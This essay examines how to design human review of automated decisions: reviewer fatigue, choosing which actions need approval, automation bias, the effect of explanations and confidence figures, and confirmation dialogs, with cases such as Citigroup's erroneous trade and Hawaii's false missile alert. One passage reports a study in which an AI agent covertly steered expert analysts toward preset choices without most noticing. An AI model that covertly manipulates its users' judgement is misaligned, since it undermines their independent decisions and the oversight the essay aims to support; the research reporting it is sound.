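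If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to ask about nearly everything. Turan set the penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked at 50 times the penalty for a needless request. The risk scores did not separate safe from dangerous actions well, so the system had to ask about practically all the safe actions to catch every dangerous one.

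Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, the "capacity", and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
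|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With all three capacities, asking about every action lets through more dangerous actions than asking about only some. As Turan says, this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. Turan's reviewer responds only to a running total, and Ancker's results give some reason to doubt that form of the curve, since reminders per visit mattered but the yearly number of visits did not.

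The best shares in the table also don't apply to ordinary work. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's set were dangerous, because the set was deliberately full of hard cases. An office where one action in 100 is harmful would have no reason to ask for approval of 64% of its actions.

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on what is risky, using a language model in three reviewer roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement among the roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The model rated 45 of the 125 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. How much people would disagree is unknown, but a better risk score would not settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

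### Sorting the actions

Asking for approval is one way to handle a risky action, but at a catch rate of 20% it prevents only a fifth of the harm. An organisation can sort its types of action into five groups.

| Treatment | When it fits | Example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Harm is rare and small | Correcting the format of a flat number |
| Log | Single errors are small, but many could add up | Sending reminders about missing documents |
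| Make reversible | A mistake will come to light, and a delay or backup allows people to undo it | Moving deleted documents to a folder for 90 days |
| Ask | The possible loss is large, and a reviewer can tell good cases from bad | Refusing support, or changing the account for payments |
| Forbid | The possible loss is so grave that a missed error is unacceptable, and there is little need for the software to take the action | Sending applicants' files to an outside address |

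It helps to fill the "ask" group last, because making an action reversible reduces the loss even when a reviewer would have missed the mistake. If the office can restore nine in ten wrongly deleted documents, the folder removes 90% of the loss, while a confirmation request that catches 20% of wrong deletions removes 20%. The folder only works if someone notices the missing document within 90 days, so the office has to base that period on how long such mistakes usually take to surface.

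Designers can forbid software from taking an action while leaving users a way to get it done. In automatic mode, Anthropic's coding agent may not send secrets to outside destinations, but users can leave that mode or run the command themselves.

Someone also needs to read the log, though not at the moment of the action. They can check a sample each week for patterns, such as hundreds of reminders to the same applicant. Showing the reviewer a mild reminder is a poor substitute. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that reminders in one hospital's system stopped 517 of 52,146 questionable prescriptions (1%), while more forceful warnings stopped 54%.

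The remaining actions have to fit the time available for review. If the clerk can read 24 files properly in a day, the office should rank the actions by chance of harm times size of loss and give her the top 24. If the 25th also deserves a proper reading, the office needs another reviewer or has to hold that action until the next day, because adding it to the clerk's list would take attention away from the other 24.

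### Who decides what nobody sees

A filter moves the judgement to whoever sets it. If the housing office decides that account changes below €200 a month need no approval, the clerk never sees them and cannot object. The person who chose the €200 limit has in effect approved all those changes in advance, perhaps without considering applicants whose rent is €200.

Such choices can vary widely between hospitals. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* describes a test of 19 systems at 13 American sites. Researchers entered simulated prescriptions for drug pairs from a federally sponsored high-priority list, and only 69% of the pairs produced an alert. A doctor who sees no warning cannot tell whether the combination is safe or someone has switched the alert off. The Baltimore hospital relied on a commercial supplier's severity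 levels and may have removed some important alerts and kept some worthless ones, according to the study of its change.

But asking about everything does not leave the judgement with the reviewer in any useful sense. Someone who reviews 200 requests and catches 5% of the harmful actions also lets most of them through, without choosing which ones or leaving a rule that others could examine. With a filter, people can at least take time to decide what to let through, write the decision down and correct it. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the Dutch researchers published one list of drug combinations that need alerts in intensive care and another of combinations that do not, so a doctor who disagrees can point to the entry.

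This answer works only if the filter is open to the people it affects and someone checks the actions it leaves out. In the example with 200 actions, the 180 that nobody asks about contain an average of 0.4 harmful ones, or one in 450. If 200 actions arrive every day and a colleague thoroughly examines 18 of those 180, a harmful one will turn up about every 25 days. This is slow, but it gives the office around 15 cases a year to use in correcting the filter. The office should also record who set each limit and why, so that the clerk knows whom to ask when a limit looks wrong.

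## Presenting a recommendation so that it can be refused

Suppose the housing office has ranked its files well, and the clerk now gets only the 24 a day that most need human review. Her screen still shows the score and the suggested refusal before the documents. She can disagree, but this order makes it easier to agree. The office can change the suggestion's wording, its timing and the reasons given with it, and researchers have run experiments on all three.

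### Describing the situation or telling the reviewer what to do

A screen can show a condition, such as "Income above the limit in March", or an instruction, such as "Refuse". Cockpit researchers call the first a *status display* and the second a *command display*.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status and command displays in a study of 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges the problem may make it worse. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. The aid was wrong on some approaches. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice started to form and whether the autopilot was on.

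Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The loss was particularly large with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A likely reason is that a pilot who reads about ice on the tail still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice there. A command lets the pilot skip that step. But a wrong status display also did harm, so neutral wording reduces the harm without eliminating it, and groups of nine are too small to measure the reduction precisely.

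An earlier cockpit study had a similar result. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The paper also cites a 2010 research review that concluded that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's analysis.

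When an aircraft is seconds from hitting a mountain, the command "Pull up" is a better warning than a description of the terrain, because the pilot has no time to work out what to do. The housing clerk has twenty minutes for a file, so lack of time doesn't justify the office telling her to refuse.

The score of 82 describes the software's conclusion rather than the applicant's situation, although it looks like a status display because it is a number and not an order. The reviewer cannot compare the score with anything in the file. A line about the applicant's income in March is more useful to her because she can check it against the payslip.

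### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied people who plan airline routes around bad weather. Some had only tools for drawing and testing routes, while others also saw a route the computer worked out. When the computer's route was poor, planners who saw it early were more likely to settle for it. Seeing it early seemed to affect how they assessed the whole situation, including the alternatives, as well as which route they picked.

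This suggests holding the recommendation back until the person has had time to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this. They call them *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps at the moment of decision that push people to reason instead of following a rule of thumb such as "the computer is usually right".

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, such as the rice next to a curry, and suggested replacing something harmless. Participants could notice the missing ingredient by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the picture.

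Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows the share of answers that named the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
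| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Participants who saw the AI's suggestions at once followed 64% of the wrong ones, while those in the forcing designs followed 48%. Most of the first group's other answers were wrong in other ways. Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people who saw no suggestions still did much better on the same meals.

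Over all meals, forcing made no detectable difference, apparently because people who stop to think also reject some good advice. If the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, the averages in the table imply that participants who saw its suggestion at once were right on about 72% of those, and participants in the forcing designs on about 67%. Buçinca and colleagues detected no differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show whether committing, waiting or asking works best.

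Trained professionals might resist wrong suggestions better than online participants who know little about carbohydrates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

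| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't include the readers' accuracy without any suggestion, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones misleading. Starting the experiment with ten correct suggestions also encourages more trust than a new product in a hospital might.

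*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave better protection. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without the markings. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. With so few readers, the result could depend on one or two individuals.

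Unlike these two studies, the two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied when the suggestion appeared. In one, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care doctors named the disease in 12 photographs. Some participants decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion along with the photograph, decided, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden.

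The order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final answers in either experiment, but it did seem to affect how much people relied on the AI. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Seeing the suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, though that increase was not statistically detectable after adjustments. It raised the share by 19 points among doctors who also got a written explanation from a language model. But each participant saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so one lucky guess could change whether they counted as deferential.

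Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. I think their results support only the weaker claim that the order probably affects reliance on the AI.

 

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, says more cautiously that such designs "may mitigate overreliance".

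Xu and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy. But without the AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the figure. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did in the same task, which is better evidence that training helps.

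People do not always keep a view they have committed to. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes from data used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts ended up with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

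Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. If it agreed with half of them, they would follow it in about 77% of cases, which is less than 86% but still far from independent of its recommendation. Both options were reasonable, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. However, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, so people may not notice this influence.

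Holding advice back can also make it less useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped when given later. For example, a doctor who has not thought of a rare disease needs to be reminded of it early.

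A designer can get some of both benefits by separating facts from conclusions. If the software has found an unusual payment on page 14 of a bank statement, the clerk should see that at the start, because she might otherwise miss it. The software can show its suggested refusal after she has made up her mind. The order can also affect how much jurors blame a professional for a mistake.

### Reasons that people can check

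An explanation is supposed to help the reviewer see where the machine went wrong. It can also work as an advertisement for the recommendation.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others saw recommendations with a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased agreement further but did not improve decisions.

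*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a newer version of the study. The proposals were real entries to an MIT Solve competition for solutions to social problems, and the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Evaluators who read rationales rejected many more of the ideas the panel would have advanced. The researchers think these evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of doing their own checking.

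In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but in the newer version only the group given bare recommendations did. The rationales didn't make people better at spotting the AI's mistakes in either version. This matters for the housing office because its mistakes also include wrong rejections, which are hard to discover. An applicant who gets a well-written refusal may not appeal.

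Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the LLM explanations were. No version meaningfully changed accuracy compared with a simple prediction, but there was evidence that explanations made people rely more on the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Relying more on the machine can still raise average accuracy if the machine is usually right. In Xu's experiment, a prediction from the AI raised the accuracy of members of the public by 8.6 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With a language model's explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. Because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images, people with the explanation gained 7.7 points overall and people without it 4.8, although this difference was not statistically detectable. On these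 figures, adding the explanation would raise average accuracy above that with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But it would also make people worse at catching the AI's errors, so it is a poor choice if they are there to catch the rare serious one.

Doctors in Xu's second experiment gained the least from these explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points, about eight points less than with a bare prediction, but this difference too could be due to chance. The explanations also helped the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

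Spitzer and colleagues reported the most encouraging result. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were too small to distinguish from chance.

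In Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning helped mainly when the model was right. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time when they saw the reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% when they saw only the diagnosis. When the model was wrong, they followed it in about 30% of cases with the reasoning and 25% to 31% without it, so the reasoning did not help them catch more of the model's errors. These figures only partly support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise those errors.

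The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer detectable among patients for whom all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong, but that comparison left out many of the cases in which advice could make a difference.

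Whether an explanation helps people find errors may depend on how much work the explanation takes to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text either by reading the text or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so people accepted the answer. The researcher Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

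One of Spitzer's example explanations mentions that the patient had been blind in one eye for several years, which a radiologist can find in the description within seconds. A rationale for why an untested invention will fail gives an evaluator much less to look up. The clerk can quickly verify that "the tenancy agreement ends on 31 March", but "high-risk profile" is useless to them. Being able to check also has some legal weight, because US rules on medical decision-support software depend partly on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

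An explanation that people understand may still lead them to override the wrong recommendations. In McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, De-Arteaga describes participants who were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

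People may also avoid the explanation. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI had rated one applicant as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to, particularly when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid. A small link to "reasons" is therefore a weak safeguard if the employer gives people a financial incentive not to open it.

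One promising approach is to explain how the machine's answer differs from the person's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is about predicting what the person would have chosen and giving an explanation that addresses that choice. If the clerk has already recorded her view, the software doesn't need to predict it. It can point out that it counted a March payment she left out, and she can decide whether the payment should count. If such explanations also improve people's skills, they would counteract the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

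Much of what vendors sell as explainable has never been tested on people. According to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade and found that only 126, or 0.7%, backed up their claims with tests on people. They had expected 30% to 40%.

### What a confidence figure can tell the reviewer

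A confidence figure could help the clerk decide which suggestions to examine most closely. The review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found more automation bias when people weren't told how confident the system was in each case. But in the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was uncertain did not detectably improve on the explanation alone. In Xu's experiment, the members of the public saw a confidence figure with the bare prediction, and wrong predictions still misled them.

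A confidence figure helps only if it is lower when the software is wrong. If the software has overlooked a document, the figure can still be high because it doesn't account for what that document says. The reviewer should therefore read the documents even when the figure is high.

The clerk also needs to know what the number means. Her 82 could mean an 82% chance that the applicant does not qualify, or that the applicant looks riskier than 82% of all applicants. In the second case, if the software ranks everyone perfectly and only the riskiest 5% do not qualify, this applicant does qualify.

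A record of past results would be easier to understand. If staff have thoroughly rechecked 200 similar suggestions and found 24 wrong, the screen can show "24 of 200 similar suggestions were wrong". The office should not use successful appeals to count errors, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

### A new screen for the clerk

The office can now rebuild the screen from the opening example.

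| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| First thing the clerk sees | Score of 82 | Payslips and tenancy agreement, next to the rules that apply |
| Wording | "Suggested decision: refuse" | "Income in March: €1,940. Limit: €1,800." |
| Software's conclusion | Visible from the start | Visible after she records her own view |
| Reasons | None | The main reason for each side, with links to the documents |
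| Choices | "Confirm" | "Grant", "Refuse" and "Ask for more information" |
| Preselected answer | "Confirm" highlighted | None |

The clerk opens a file and sees the applicant's income for every month, because showing only March, when it was too high, would already suggest a refusal. She reads the payslips and records whether she thinks the applicant qualifies. The software then shows its own conclusion, that the March income is too high, and the main point against it. The March income includes a one-off payment of €200, which the rules may exclude, and without it the applicant is €60 below the limit.

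Putting the evidence first mainly helps a reviewer who would otherwise not look at it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish failing to look from a stronger form of automation bias, in which people have seen the contrary evidence and still defer to the machine. To counter the stronger form, they propose, among other things, *defeaters*, which are considerations that undermine a conclusion. The line about the one-off payment is a defeater because it gives the clerk a specific reason to doubt the refusal, unlike a general warning that "the software can make mistakes".

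The software must not reveal its conclusion by accident. If it approves clear grants without the clerk and sends her only possible refusals, she knows as soon as a file appears that it is a possible refusal. The office could mix in some files that the software would have granted, without marking them. This takes some of her time, but it makes her first judgement more independent and shows how often she would refuse people whom the software would have approved.

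Offering several options can make people more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, more than twice as often as with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. This problem is smaller for the clerk because her three choices cover every decision she can make at this stage. It would return if the screen listed five possible reasons for refusal, because she might then look for the best reason to refuse instead of considering whether to refuse.

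None of these experiments tested preselected buttons, but a highlighted answer lets the clerk finish a file without choosing anything. The office then cannot tell from its records whether the clerk made a decision or clicked by reflex. The three buttons should therefore have the same size and colour, and none should be preselected.

Accepting a recommendation and rejecting it should take the same amount of work. Many systems ask for a written justification only when the reviewer rejects the recommendation. If the system recommends denying support, and granting it takes a paragraph while denying it takes a click, a clerk with a full queue has a reason to deny it. The office could instead ask her to mark the document that decided the case, whichever way she decides.

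### What the new screen costs

The new screen takes more time. If recording a first view and comparing it with the software's adds two minutes to a twenty-minute review, the clerk can finish 21 files in an eight-hour day instead of 24. The office then has to hire more staff, let applicants wait longer, or send her fewer files. If it keeps the old target, she will probably enter any first view that gets her to the next page.

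Users may also like the design less. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than an immediate suggestion, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, though those differences could be chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is more worrying for a designer. An office that chooses a design based on a satisfaction survey could end up with the one that helps users catch the fewest errors.

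The benefits may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, those with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively, so the design helped the second group too.

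The remaining drawback is that people reject some good advice. Suppose the software is right about 900 of 1,000 files, and the clerk reacts to the new screen as the participants reacted to the forcing designs. She would decide correctly on 19 more of the 100 files where the software was wrong, but make about 45 more mistakes on the 900 where it was right, for a net increase of about 26 mistakes. If people react this way, forcing them to think raises overall accuracy only when the software is right less than about 79% of the time.

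A trained clerk with the documents in front of her should lose less accuracy than an online participant guessing at carbohydrates, so the real numbers may be better. The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. In files where the software suggests refusal, the 19 corrected errors mean that families get support they are entitled to, and the 45 new ones mean that people get money they should not have. The new screen is worth using despite its lower accuracy if a wrong refusal does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong grant. That seems likely when a family could lose its home after a refusal and the office can recover some of the money from a wrong grant. For reminders about missing documents, where either kind of error does little harm, the office can keep the old screen.

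## Building a confirmation step that catches errors

When the clerk grants an application, the software prepares a payment and opens a box that reads "Are you sure?" She has clicked "Yes" on every payment this year. The box is the last chance to stop a wrong payment, but it doesn't help her recognise one.

A tenant paying her rent might make a slip, such as typing an extra zero, or act on a false belief, such as paying a landlord who sold the building last month. In both cases she would answer yes to "Are you sure?", because she still intends to make the payment and doesn't know anything is wrong with it. To be useful, the confirmation box has to show her something that could conflict with what she believes, such as last month's amount next to this month's.

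The same box also appears before harmless actions, such as closing a file without saving a note. After enough repetitions, she clicks the button and then the box without stopping to decide.

### What repetition does to a warning

Much of the evidence on this reflex comes from security software, because computers show people so many warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with more repetitions.

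Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer, using scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. People paid less and less attention to the warnings, although their attention partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded these warnings much less by the end.

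The field experiment is stronger evidence than the drop in brain activity. People recognise any picture more easily the second time, so the drop doesn't prove they have stopped understanding the warning. Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation when clinics introduced new reminders for doctors, so its speed probably depends on the warning and the kind of work.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

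On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell shares worth US$58 million. The order screen had one field for the sale's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains why the British regulator fined the firm. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit cost US$7,684.40, so the software prepared to sell shares worth US$444 billion.

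The trader did check the value before continuing, but the field they checked multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down and the software used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings in a single list. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the second regulator to fine the firm, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard stops. The trader could dismiss the other 646 together. The box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down.

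Most of the warnings were about individual stocks, for example that an order exceeded US$50 million or 30% of the stock's usual daily trading. One warning was about the sale as a whole, which had exceeded a limit of US$100 million. This was probably the most useful one, because the sale the trader had in mind was below that limit. But it was at the bottom of the list, and instead of the total it gave the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the firm's term for the total value.)

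The hard stops removed orders worth US$248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on one more box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the remaining 291 orders with a total value of about US$196 billion.

So stating the amount is not always enough to catch an error, even when the amount is more than 3,000 times too large. The regulators mention only two figures in this last box, the number of orders and their total value, and they mention nothing to compare them with. The trader had also just checked the value and dismissed a long list of warnings, and may have expected the last box to be a formality.

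Citigroup sold shares worth US$1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest about 14 minutes later. An index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%. The firm lost US$48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

A hard stop on the total value would have prevented all of this, and no change of wording would have been as reliable against an error of this size. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard stop since 2013, set at US$4 billion by the time of the London trade. The firm added the same limit in London 11 days after the trade.

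However, US$4 billion is 69 times what the trader wanted to sell. If the trader had used the right field but typed an extra zero, the sale would have been US$580 million, and the new limit would have let it through. The firm still needs a good warning for errors like that. One line could replace the long list: "You are selling shares worth US$580 million. This desk's usual limit is US$100 million." If the software can't work out the total, it should stop rather than fill in a plausible number.

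### Hawaii's missile alert

On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. There was no missile, and the agency was running a drill.

*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own investigation, describes the menu on the officer's screen. "Test missile alert" sent a message inside the agency, and "Missile alert" sent one to the public. The officer selected "Missile alert", and the computer displayed a confirmation prompt.

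*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation of early findings by the Federal Communications Commission, reports that the confirmation box asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The software used the same wording for tests and real alerts, and the box did not show the text of the message again. Hawaii's emergency management agency had by then practised its missile checklist 26 times, so its staff had had many chances to get used to answering "yes".

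Oliveira recommended that the box name the action, as in "Are you sure you want to send a 'Real World Ballistic Missile Alert'". This would help an officer who had selected the wrong line in the menu, but it might not have helped this one. The recording that started the drill began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "This is not a drill". The officer later said they had heard only the second phrase and believed the attack was real.

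Wiley could not judge whether the officer really believed a missile was coming, because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* shows that the FCC accepted the claim in its final report. If the claim is true, a clearer question would have got the same answer, since someone who believes a missile is coming wants to send a real alert.

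The other officers on duty knew it was a drill. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the FCC, concludes that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. Hawaii's emergency management agency adopted such a rule and asked its supplier to separate tests from real alerts more clearly. Wiley notes that other agencies commonly use a separate login or application for real alerts, and that some software marks tests with colours or watermarks. Such marks can help a person catch a mistake before reaching the confirmation box.

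### Asking for more than a click

Doctors sometimes order a drug or a test for the wrong patient. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* mentions a case in which someone mistook a newborn for his mother and ordered psychiatric drugs for him. Because of such errors, hospitals have tested confirmation steps that are harder to complete by reflex.

To count these errors, researchers look for orders that a doctor cancels within ten minutes and then places for another patient within the next ten. About three quarters of the orders they find this way are real wrong-patient errors. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports an estimate of 5,246 such orders at four hospitals in 2009, or about 14 a day. The method finds only errors that the doctor noticed quickly, so it misses the ones most likely to reach a patient.

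Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues used this method in a randomised trial with three groups (*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, 2013; described in Columbia University's *Our Impact*). Staff in one group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to verify them. Staff in another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The control group had no extra step. The click reduced wrong-patient orders by 16%, and typing the details reduced them by 41%.

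Retyping a patient's details can catch an error in two ways. When a doctor has the wrong record open and types from memory, she enters the details of the patient she has in mind, and they don't match the record. If she copies the details from the screen instead, she has to look at them first and may notice that they belong to someone else.

Two other projects had similar results. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a hospital that introduced retyping in its emergency department. Doctors in five New York emergency departments had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

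| Step | Fall in wrong-patient orders | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| One click (Adelman and colleagues) | 16% | One click |
| Retyping (Adelman and colleagues) | 41% | 6.6 seconds per ordering session |
| Retyping in one emergency department | 35% | 6.2 seconds at first, 4.0 for experienced users |
| Forced pause in five emergency departments | 30% | 2.1 minutes per shift |

Only the first two rows come from a randomised trial. The 35% comes from an eight-week project, which is too short to show whether the effect lasts. Experienced users may have become faster because they learned where to type, or because they started filling in the fields without thinking about the patient.

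The forced pause took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error it prevented. At 2.1 minutes per shift, it would prevent one error per doctor in about 43 shifts.

Retyping prevents more errors than a click but takes more time per prevented error. Suppose one ordering session in 1,000 is for the wrong patient and a click takes one second. Over 1,000 sessions, clicking takes 17 minutes and prevents 0.16 errors on average, or 1.7 hours per prevented error. Retyping takes 110 minutes and prevents 0.41 errors, or 4.5 hours per prevented error. A hospital could therefore require retyping before dangerous drugs and use a click, or nothing, before routine blood tests.

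### Changing the box and auditing the answers

Another way to keep people from confirming by reflex is to vary how the box looks. Anderson and colleagues and Vance and colleagues also tested warnings whose appearance changed between showings. People habituated to these warnings more slowly, and in the three-week phone experiment they continued to heed them more than people who saw the standard warning.

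Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving Security Decisions with Polymorphic and Audited Dialogs*, also changed what the user had to do. Their program asked users about an email attachment before opening it, to find out whether the risk was justified. It kept changing the form of the required answers and made users wait before they could respond. A second version also told users that it would forward their answers to auditors, who could suspend users for unjustified answers.

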